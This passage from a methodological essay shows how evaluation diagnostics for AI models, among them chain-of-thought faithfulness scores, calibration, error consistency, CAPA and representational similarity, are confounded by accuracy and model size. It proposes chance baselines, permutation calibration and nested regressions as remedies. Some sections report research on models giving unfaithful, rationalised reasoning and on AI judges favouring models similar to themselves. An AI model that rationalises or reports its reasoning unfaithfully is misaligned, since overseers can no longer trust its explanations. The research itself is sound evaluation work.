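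But accuracy limits what $U$ can be. A model that gets a share $a$ of the questions right without reasoning and a share $b$ right with it must get at least $a + b - 1$ of them right both times. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% both with and without reasoning on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, so its two answers had to match on at least about 92% of the questions, whether or not the reasoning affected them. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the same model scored 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, so at least 15% of its answers had to change.

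The fuller tests have a similar problem. If you list the eight benchmarks from most to least faithful according to the truncation test, their accuracies without reasoning are 28%, 42%, 68%, 71%, 59%, 82%, 88% and 96%. Only the fifth, TruthfulQA, clearly departs from the rising order.

### How letter bias hid the link

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on the same eight benchmarks with three families of open models. The models were three sizes of Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), six of FLAN-T5 and its relative FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and six of Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). At first, accuracy explained almost none of the variation in $U$ ($R^2 = 0.025$).

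Small models obscured the link because they tend to pick the same letter whatever the question. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every ARC Easy question, but got only 23% right. Without reasoning, it scored 100% on TruthfulQA, which always lists the correct answer first, and 26% after the answers were shuffled. The weakest models had a high $U$ because of letter bias and the strongest because they were usually right, so a straight line fitted badly.

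To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffling the options the second time. They called the share of questions on which the model chose the same letter $N$, and divided:

$$U_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in this new score. It explained 86% when the options were instead shuffled between the two conditions and the division was left out.

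The score's formula makes a strong correlation with accuracy hard to avoid. Take a test with four options per question. A model that always answers A has $U = 1$ and $N = 1$, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random has $U = 0.25$ and $N = 0.25$, so it also scores 1. A model that recalls every answer correctly has $U = 1$, but shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time, so $N = 0.25$ and it scores 4. None of these models does any reasoning, so the higher score comes from recall alone.

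What we need is a *chance baseline*, the value a diagnostic takes when there is nothing to detect. If a model's two answers to a four-option question are related only through its accuracy, and its wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, they should match at a rate of

$$E = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{3}$$

The table applies this to Bentham and colleagues' results for ARC Easy with the options shuffled between conditions. The last column, $(U - E)/(1 - E)$, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the model shows.

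| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Same answer ($U$) | Expected from accuracy ($E$) | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 25.4% | 26.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.00 |
| FLAN-T5 248M | 53.1% | 49.2% | 59.0% | 34.0% | 0.38 |
| FLAN-T5 783M | 53.4% | 57.5% | 46.6% | 37.3% | 0.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.7% | 71.0% | 67.3% | 55.5% | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.6% | 79.0% | 75.4% | 65.8% | 0.28 |
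| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 91.1% | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.34 |

The largest Llama model is far less faithful than the 248-million-parameter FLAN-T5 when judged by $U$ (89% against 59%), but the order reverses after the correction. We can't learn much about faithfulness from the corrected column because it covers only six models on one benchmark. However, it does show that accuracy accounts for most of the differences in $U$.

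### What the replication does and doesn't prove

Bentham and colleagues caution against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful. They also suggest that the score could mislead because a capable model may have learned the facts in its reasoning steps during training, so it can reach the same answer without writing them down.

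Lanham and colleagues had predicted that stronger models would rely less on written reasoning because they can often answer without it. If they are right, even a perfect measure of reliance on reasoning would correlate with accuracy. The $R^2$ of 0.74 is therefore consistent with $U$ measuring either that reliance or only accuracy, and it doesn't prove that large models reason faithfully. Separating the two explanations requires an independent measure of faithfulness, and Lanham and colleagues list the lack of one as a key limitation of their work.

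Some newer tests look for contradictions instead of using $U$. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) separately asks models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and finds that their answers sometimes systematically justify yes to both or no to both. The rates reach 13% in some production models, but are 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking turned on.

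A contradictory pair is better evidence of rationalisation, since at least one of the two arguments must be wrong. But accuracy still affects the count. If X and Y differ in size, each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so a model that is 99% accurate can contradict itself on at most 2% of pairs. Accuracy makes models look more faithful on this test and less faithful on Lanham's, so switching to contradictions doesn't separate faithfulness from accuracy. Reporting contradictory pairs as a share of the pairs with at least one error would be a start.

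### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a popular way to score confidence, is the average squared gap between the confidence $c$ and the result $Y$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

To see how accuracy gets into it, group the answers by confidence and let $a_c$ be the share that are right at confidence $c$. Then split the gap in two:

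$$c - Y = (c - a_c) + (a_c - Y)$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(c - a_c)(a_c - Y)$. The cross term averages zero, because $Y$ averages $a_c$ among answers with confidence $c$. The second square averages $a_c(1 - a_c)$, the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $a_c$. So

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1 - a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

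Only the first term compares confidence with results. Its square root is the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error. The refinement term shrinks as a model approaches 100% accuracy, however badly it judges its own confidence. Here are three imaginary models, each of which reports the same confidence on every question:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
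|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The second model is overconfident and the third is perfectly calibrated, yet the second has a much better Brier score.

Real models show the same pattern. Ren and colleagues, who used a version of the Brier score that covers every answer option, correlated both measures with accuracy:

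| Models and test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base models, MMLU | 98.6% | 2.5% |
| Vision models, ImageNet (labelled photographs) | 98.5% | 15.2% |

They conclude that the Brier score may be fine for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy hardly changes, but is highly misleading for comparing different models. RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, a difference that accuracy would not have shown.

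Ren and colleagues recommend using RMS calibration error in both settings, which goes a little too far because refinement is also informative. A fourth model could be 60% accurate but report 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and be right on 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. Like the third model, it would have an RMS calibration error of zero. But users could tell from its confidence which answers to trust, and its refinement term would be 0.15 instead of 0.24. It would be better to report the two terms separately, next to accuracy, and to compare refinement only between models of similar accuracy.

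### Agreement between models

Some diagnostics compare two models by how often they are right or wrong on the same questions. Suppose their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated. Both are right with probability $p_1 p_2$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, so by chance they agree at a rate of

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, subtract this from the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ and divide by the most that could remain. They call the result error consistency:

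$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate and agree on 88% of items. By chance they would agree on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$, so $\kappa = 0.06/0.18 = 0.33$. Two models that are each 60% accurate and agree on only 68% of items have the same $\kappa$, because their chance agreement is $0.36 + 0.16 = 52\%$ and $0.16/0.48 = 0.33$. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) interprets $\kappa$ for equally accurate models as the share of items on which one model would have to copy the other's result, responding independently on the rest, to produce the observed agreement. That share is a third for both pairs.

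The correction matters in practice. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 image-recognition networks on altered pictures, such as silhouettes. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%, so chance alone would make people agree with each other more than the networks would. After the correction, the networks agreed with each other more than people did. The networks agreed with people at close to the chance rate on two of the three kinds of altered picture.

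However, Geirhos and colleagues note that $\kappa$ "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". If one model is 95% accurate and another 65%, they must differ on at least 30% of the items, so $\kappa$ can be at most 0.18. Two models that are both 95% accurate can reach 1. If a researcher compares many models with one strong reference model, the weaker ones may therefore look less similar to it just because they are less accurate.

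The difficulty of the questions causes a less obvious problem. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, points out that $\kappa$ is a rescaled covariance, so it measures whether two systems find the same items hard. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right, and the models succeed or fail independently on the hard half. Two models that get 20% of the hard half right are 60% accurate overall, and their $\kappa$ is 0.67. If they get 80% of the hard half right, they are 90% accurate and $\kappa$ drops to 0.11. If half of the test is impossible instead of easy, $\kappa$ rises with accuracy, although in both cases the models have nothing in common except which half is harder for them.

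A better baseline would account for each question's difficulty. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes each pair of models and uses the other models in the panel to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer to each question.

### CAPA, a stricter measure of agreement

Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they are different answers. It also ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to fix both problems. It keeps the formula for $\kappa$ but changes what goes into it. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities.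 Chance agreement becomes

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option and $k$ is the number of options. (If $k$ varies, they average $1/(k-1)$ over the questions.) This is the baseline from the table on reasoning, with probabilities in place of accuracies.

Suppose two fully confident models are 60% accurate on a four-option test and miss the same questions, but always choose different wrong options. Their error consistency is a perfect 1, but their CAPA is 0.32.

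Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study what happens when AI models evaluate or train one another. They had nine models judge whether 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across the judges.

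Some of that correlation came from accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a strong judge. Removing the part of each quantity that accuracy predicts reduced the bias towards similar models but did not eliminate it. The correlation that remained, called the *partial correlation*, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Another experiment trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more when the two were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, and the variance explained fell from 72% to 12%. So even if a score's formula corrects for accuracy, it isn't safe to leave accuracy out of the controls.

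Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This is the most worrying finding because, if it holds, a strong model might miss another strong model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found highly correlated errors among larger and more accurate models, even when their architectures and providers differed.

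These results agree, but a faulty test could produce the same trend. Suppose 10% of the questions on a ten-option test have a wrong answer marked as correct. Two fully confident models that each know half of the true answers, and are otherwise unrelated, would have a CAPA of 0.05. If each knew 90% of the true answers, their CAPA would be 0.44, because they would usually give the same true answer to the mismarked questions and be scored as making the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts against this explanation. Removing faulty questions and recomputing the trend would be a more direct check.

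CAPA also depends on confidence. If two identical models give 60% probability to the correct option on every four-option question and split the rest evenly, their CAPA is zero. If they are fully confident in each answer, it is 1. Goel and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were overconfident and showed a stronger trend towards similar errors, so confidence may explain some of the difference. They report consistent trends with other similarity measures, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

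### Simulate models that differ only in accuracy

For most formulas, simulating the score's link with accuracy is easier than deriving it. Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of independent observers five times at each point on a 4,200 by 4,200 grid of accuracies to find the range of $\kappa$ that chance alone would produce. A much smaller simulation is enough to check a new diagnostic.

1. Give each simulated question a difficulty, based on the share of real models that get it right.
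2. Create perhaps 20 models with accuracies from chance level to 95%. Each should be more likely to get easy questions right, but they should have nothing else in common. Spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options.
3. Add any other inputs that the diagnostic needs, using the same rule for every model. For a calibration score, for example, set each confidence equal to the true probability of being right.
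4. Compute the diagnostic exactly as for real models, and plot it against accuracy.
5. Repeat the simulation a thousand times to find the middle 95% of scores at each accuracy.

If the plot is flat, the formula probably has no built-in link to accuracy. If it slopes, the researcher should use the curve as the chance baseline and analyse how far each real model lies from it at that model's accuracy. For Lanham's $U$ on a four-option test with equally difficult questions, the curve rises from 25% for a model that guesses to 81% for one that is 90% accurate, even though the simulated models do no reasoning.

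It is worth running the simulation both with and without differences in difficulty, because a researcher who ran it only without them would wrongly conclude that $\kappa$ does not depend on accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues simulated observers without these differences, $\kappa$ had essentially no correlation with chance agreement. With an easy half and a hard half, as above, $\kappa$ falls steeply as accuracy rises.

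The spread of the simulated scores matters too. On a test of 100 questions, one extra agreement raises $\kappa$ by 0.02 for two models that are 60% accurate, but by 0.06 for two that are 90% accurate. High or low values among the strongest models may therefore be noise.

A flat curve only rules out a link between accuracy and the score that comes from how the score is calculated. Real models may still score higher as they become more accurate, for any of the causal reasons that make controls necessary. The simulation also can't test scores that compare internal representations, because its answers don't come from a network.

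## Check whether size is built into the score

A score's formula can depend on model size, just as it can depend on accuracy. An effective rank, for example, can't exceed the layer's width, which is the number of values the layer outputs for each token. Diff-eRank can therefore reach higher values in wider models, which may partly explain why it rose with size.

The best-studied cases are scores that compare the internal representations of two models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that many of these scores rise with width and depth even when the two models have nothing in common.

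### Two ways to compare representations

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Part of their argument is that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. To test this, a researcher gives photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then checks whether photographs that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

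The representations form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each of the $n$ photograph-caption pairs. Their widths, $d_X$ and $d_Y$, are the numbers of columns. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts each column's mean and then computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the columns of $X$ vary together with the columns of $Y$. The denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. A high CKA means that items with similar representations in one model also tend to have similar representations in the other, across the whole dataset.

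Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each item $i$, it lists the $k$ closest items in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share that appears in both lists:

$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

If the models share three of ten neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. The score depends only on which neighbours the models share, not on how far away those neighbours are.

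### Wide models look alike by chance

Suppose both tables contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between any column of $X$ and any column of $Y$ is zero, but an estimate from $n$ samples will miss zero by a little, and the square of that miss averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA adds up squares, so positive and negative misses don't cancel. There are $d_X d_Y$ pairs of columns, so the sample covariance matrix $C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ has an average total of

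$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_X\,d_Y}{n-1}$$

Gröger and colleagues conclude that chance CKA grows in proportion to width over sample size. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, gives actual values. Let both tables have width $d$, and treat $n-1$ as $n$. The numerator is then $d^2/n$. Within each table, the covariance matrix has $d$ diagonal entries close to 1 and about $d^2$ other entries whose squares average $1/n$, so its squares sum to about $d + d^2/n$. Dividing gives

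$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d^2/n}{d + d^2/n} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,000 samples, two unrelated models would score about 0.43 at width 768 and 0.80 at width 4,096. With 10,000 samples, they would score 0.07 and 0.29.

Width also inflates CKA when the models have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove that in a simple model with a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with $n$ fixed, however weak the signal. By the same approximation, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as 0.58 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096.

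These figures assume that features vary equally in every direction, and real features usually don't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA when items are paired at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $P$ is the participation ratio, which, like effective rank, estimates how many directions the features use. Two models of width 4,096 that each use only about 50 directions would have a chance CKA of 0.05 on 1,000 samples. Models of equal width can have different chance baselines, so adding width to the controls can't fully remove the effect.

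The neighbour measure's average score for unrelated models doesn't depend on their width. Each of the first model's $k$ neighbours has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being on the second model's list, where $n$ is the number of items, so the average score is also $k/(n-1)$. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

### Deep models get more chances to match

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score tends to rise by chance as the number of pairs grows, and deeper models have more pairs. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while a model with 24 layers and one with 80 have 1,920.

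To see how much higher, suppose that chance scores average $\mu$ and that each one exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ or more with a probability of at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets their spread. The probability that at least one of $M$ scores does so is at most $M$ times as large. This limit drops below 1 once $t$ passes $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, and then falls quickly. The average maximum is therefore at most

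$$\mu + c\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$$

for a constant $c$. The limit holds even though neighbouring layers resemble each other, which only makes the maximum grow more slowly.

The value of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$ grows very slowly with $M$, rising only from $3.2\sigma$ for 144 pairs of layers to $3.9\sigma$ for 1,920. The spread, $\sigma$, is also small in large samples. For debiased CKA, a version whose chance scores average zero at any width, Shi and colleagues' formula gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.0014 with 1,024 items, so chance would add roughly 0.005 to the best of 1,920 scores. With only 50 items, $\sigma$ is about 0.03 and chance could add 0.11.

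In large samples, depth probably matters more because layers differ in their chance baselines. A deeper model, which is usually wider too, has more layers with a high baseline from which the maximum can be taken.

### Shuffle the pairs to find the chance baseline

Permutation calibration estimates the chance baseline without a formula. Shuffling the captions, so that photographs no longer go with their own captions, removes the real correspondence. The widths, the sample size and each model's features stay the same, so any remaining similarity comes from chance. Gröger and colleagues' procedure for one layer of each model is as follows.

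1. Compute the score $s$ on the correctly paired items.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and recompute the score. Repeat this $K$ times, with $K$ at least 200.
3. Sort the real score together with the $K$ shuffled ones. For a 5% significance level, take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$, add one, and divide by $K+1$. This is the p-value.
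5. Compute the calibrated score

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The last formula has the same form as error consistency, which corrects the agreement between two models' answers, but it uses a threshold where error consistency uses an average. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the formula corrects both 0.58 and 0.85 to about 0.25.

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the researcher has to calibrate the maximum itself:

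1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the items once, apply that same order to every layer of the second model, recompute all the scores, and record the highest again.
3. Repeat the second step $K$ times, then find the threshold, p-value and calibrated score from these maxima.

Using the same shuffled order for all layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still produced higher scores for deeper models. The full procedure takes little compute because the models don't have to run again. With 200 shuffles, linear CKA took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on one old graphics card.

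The shuffle is valid only if the items are interchangeable. If the dataset contains many frames from each video, for instance, the shuffle has to preserve that grouping. The baseline is also easy to beat. All 204 pairs of models that Gröger and colleagues tested beat it at the 5% level on both kinds of measure, so they could not use significance alone to determine whether similarity increases with capability.

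### What remained of the Platonic hypothesis

Those 204 pairs combined 12 language models with 17 vision models. Gröger and colleagues followed the original test, using 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia, with widths from about a fifth of the sample size to eight times the sample size. For each measure, they correlated the highest score over layers with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

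| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after rotating one table onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues say that convergence in the global measures "largely disappears". That describes debiased CKA well, but linear CKA and Procrustes kept almost half of their correlation. The neighbour measure hardly changed, which helps the original paper's case. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper found only a weak trend with CKA and used mutual nearest neighbours instead.

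From these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Plato's student. Under this hypothesis, models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They present it as a refinement because models with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours.

They also concluded that models don't agree on the distances between neighbours, because a version of CKA that counts only very close items scored near 1 before calibration and near 0 after it. This is weak evidence because if the range is so narrow that each item resembles only itself, every model looks the same and the measure can't detect agreement even if it exists.

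You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested distances more directly in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by giving less credit for a shared neighbour when its distance differed between the two models. The trend with capability weakened as they made this penalty stricter, which supports the conclusion about distances.

But You et al. dispute that the agreement is only local. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links the models shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration. However, Shi et al. found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local evidence.

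### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also challenge the finding that global convergence fades. The pair of layers with the highest chance baseline sets the threshold for a maximum, but it may not be the pair with the highest real score.

Suppose a small model and a large one are each compared with the same vision model. Their best scores are 0.30 and 0.35, both from layers with a chance baseline of 0.05. The small model has another layer with a baseline of 0.10, and the large model has one with a baseline of 0.25. Calibrating the maximum uses these higher baselines and gives 0.22 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one, which reverses their order. Using the baselines of the layers that produced the scores would give 0.26 and 0.32.

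This seems to happen in practice. Shi and colleagues measured how the highest CKA over layers changed with language-model size in four families, using rank correlations averaged over vision models:

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

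That seems right, although their evidence has gaps too. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and of OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend in those families to be statistically significant. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend fell to −0.88. The results for debiased CKA are harder to explain. Its chance average is zero for every layer, so calibration should barely affect it. Calibration moved the trend by at most 0.06 in Shi and colleagues' four families, but lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01 in Gröger and colleagues' pooled data. The two studies used different correlations and grouped the models differently, which may explain some of the difference.

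Preprocessing can matter as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues cap extreme feature values before scaling each representation to unit length. When Shi and colleagues left out the cap for BLOOMZ and compared layers at mid-depth, the trend for CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. The trend for mutual nearest neighbours went from 0.84 to −0.92, so even the measure that survived calibration depends on the cap.

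A researcher using CKA should choose the layers and preprocessing in advance, use the debiased version, and report the score at fixed layers as well as any maximum. Including more items also helps, because the chance baseline of ordinary CKA shrinks as the sample grows.

### The neighbour measure depends on the dataset

A score can depend on dataset size even when its chance baseline is low. With $k = 10$, Koepke and colleagues found that mutual nearest-neighbour agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. The second score is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the models have something in common. But ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the dataset, while ten out of 15 million are nearly identical items. When they kept $k$ at 1% of the dataset, agreement was stable. They argue that the models share broad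 categories but not fine detail, and that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is this coarse overlap. Scores from datasets of different sizes are comparable only if $k$ grows with the dataset.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levels off in newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think the captions partly explain this. They tested 21 language models and correlated accuracy on the MMLU exam questions with neighbour agreement. The correlation was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, with or without calibration. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only reduced it to 0.59, so a caption's accuracy seems to matter more than its length.

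Chance similarity can't explain the 0.66, so it is the best evidence here that something about the representations changes with capability. It doesn't show that neighbour agreement would be a useful diagnostic for someone who already has the MMLU scores. Agreement also isn't a general measure of ability, because it had no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

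### Scores for untrained networks

Designers of neural networks want to know which architecture will work best without training every candidate. Zero-cost proxies are scores meant to predict this from an untrained network, usually with a single small batch of data. Many of them add up a quantity over all the weights, so a larger network has more terms in the sum.

SynFlow shows how strong the effect can be. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), it was the best method in an early comparison, although it uses no data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the network's outputs to get a total $R$. It then multiplies each weight by the rate at which $R$ changes with that weight, and the score is the sum of these products. In a plain network without bias terms, the products within each layer add up to exactly $R$, so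 a network with $L$ layers scores $L \times R$.

A network with ten layers of width $d$ usually starts with random weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each unit sums $d$ inputs, so each layer multiplies the signal by about $\sqrt{d}$. Over ten layers the signal grows by a factor of $d^5$, and summing the $d$ outputs gives an $R$ of about $d^6$. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the score by 64 before any training. It multiplies the number of parameters by only about 4, so dividing the score by parameter count would still leave a factor of 16.

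Such scores may rank architectures well simply because larger networks tend to perform better. The obvious baselines are therefore parameter count and FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input. The survey calls both "surprisingly competitive" with all the leading proxies, and cites White and colleagues (2022), among others, who warn that proxies may be unreliable when there are many architectures to choose from. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that on large datasets, parameter count and FLOPs correlated better with performance than the proxies did, both for image classification on ImageNet and for image segmentation.

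A proxy that predicts less well than parameter count could still improve a prediction that already includes parameter count. White and colleagues and the benchmark collection *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) encourage treating the proxies as weak predictors to combine with one another or with other methods. The survey reports early successes in adding them to existing search methods. Comparing results with and without a proxy would give evidence of incremental validity only if the baseline predictor already included parameter count and FLOPs.

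## Measure the increment with nested models

After fixing the controls and checking the diagnostic's formula, a researcher can measure the increment with two regressions on the same panel. The first predicts the outcome from the controls alone, and the second adds the diagnostic. The regressions are nested, meaning that the second contains every predictor in the first, so any difference in fit comes from the diagnostic.

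### Fit twice and compare

For each AI model $i$ in a panel of $n$, let $y_i$ be the outcome, $z_i$ a control and $d_i$ the diagnostic. The two regressions are

$$\text{baseline: } y_i = a_0 + a_1 z_i + e_i \qquad\quad \text{extended: } y_i = b_0 + b_1 z_i + b_2 d_i + e'_i$$

Further controls each get their own coefficient in both. Least squares chooses the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The share of the outcome's variance that the predictions $\hat y_i$ explain is then

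$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

and the increment is $\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{ext}} - R^2_{\text{base}}$.

The F-test checks whether the increment is larger than luck would produce, by comparing it with the variance that remains unexplained:

$$F = \frac{\Delta R^2}{(1 - R^2_{\text{ext}})/(n - k - 1)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of predictors in the extended regression. If the diagnostic adds nothing, $F$ averages about 1. With around 30 models, a value above roughly 4.2 is significant at the 5% level. The test assumes that the regression errors are independent across models, which is doubtful for models from the same family.

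Partial correlation gives the same information on a different scale. Regress the outcome on the controls and keep the errors, do the same for the diagnostic, and correlate the two sets of errors. With a single control, there is a shortcut:

$$r_{yd\cdot z} = \frac{r_{yd} - r_{yz}\,r_{dz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{yz}^2)(1 - r_{dz}^2)}}$$

As in the earlier examples, the product $r_{yz}\,r_{dz}$ is the correlation to expect if the diagnostic adds nothing. The squared partial correlation is the share of the remaining variance that the diagnostic explains, so

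$$\Delta R^2 = r_{yd\cdot z}^2\,(1 - R^2_{\text{base}})$$

If a relation rises steadily but not in a straight line, a rank-based partial correlation may fit better. It is computed as before, after replacing every variable, including the controls, with its rank in the panel. *The link between adjacent codon pairs and mRNA stability*, a genetics paper, switched to ranks because its regression errors had an uneven spread. It also gives a formula for the partial correlation with any number of controls, $-D_{yd}/\sqrt{D_{yy}D_{dd}}$, where $D_{ij}$ are the entries of the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the variables.

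### Two diagnostics by hand

Suppose that log parameter count correlates at 0.80 with an outcome, so size alone explains 64% of the variance. Diagnostic A correlates at 0.70 with the outcome and 0.85 with size. Diagnostic B correlates at 0.50 with the outcome and 0.30 with size. Although A correlates more strongly with the outcome, B adds more to a linear model that already includes size. Adding B raises the explained variance to about 71.4%, while adding A raises it to only 64.1%.

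If A added nothing, its correlation with the outcome would be $0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68$, which is almost what it has. Its partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.68}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.7225)}} = \frac{0.02}{0.316} = 0.06$$

For B, the correlation to beat is $0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24$, and

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.24}{\sqrt{(1-0.64)(1-0.09)}} = \frac{0.26}{0.572} = 0.45$$

| | Diagnostic A | Diagnostic B |
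|---|---|---|
| Correlation with outcome | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with size | 0.85 | 0.30 |
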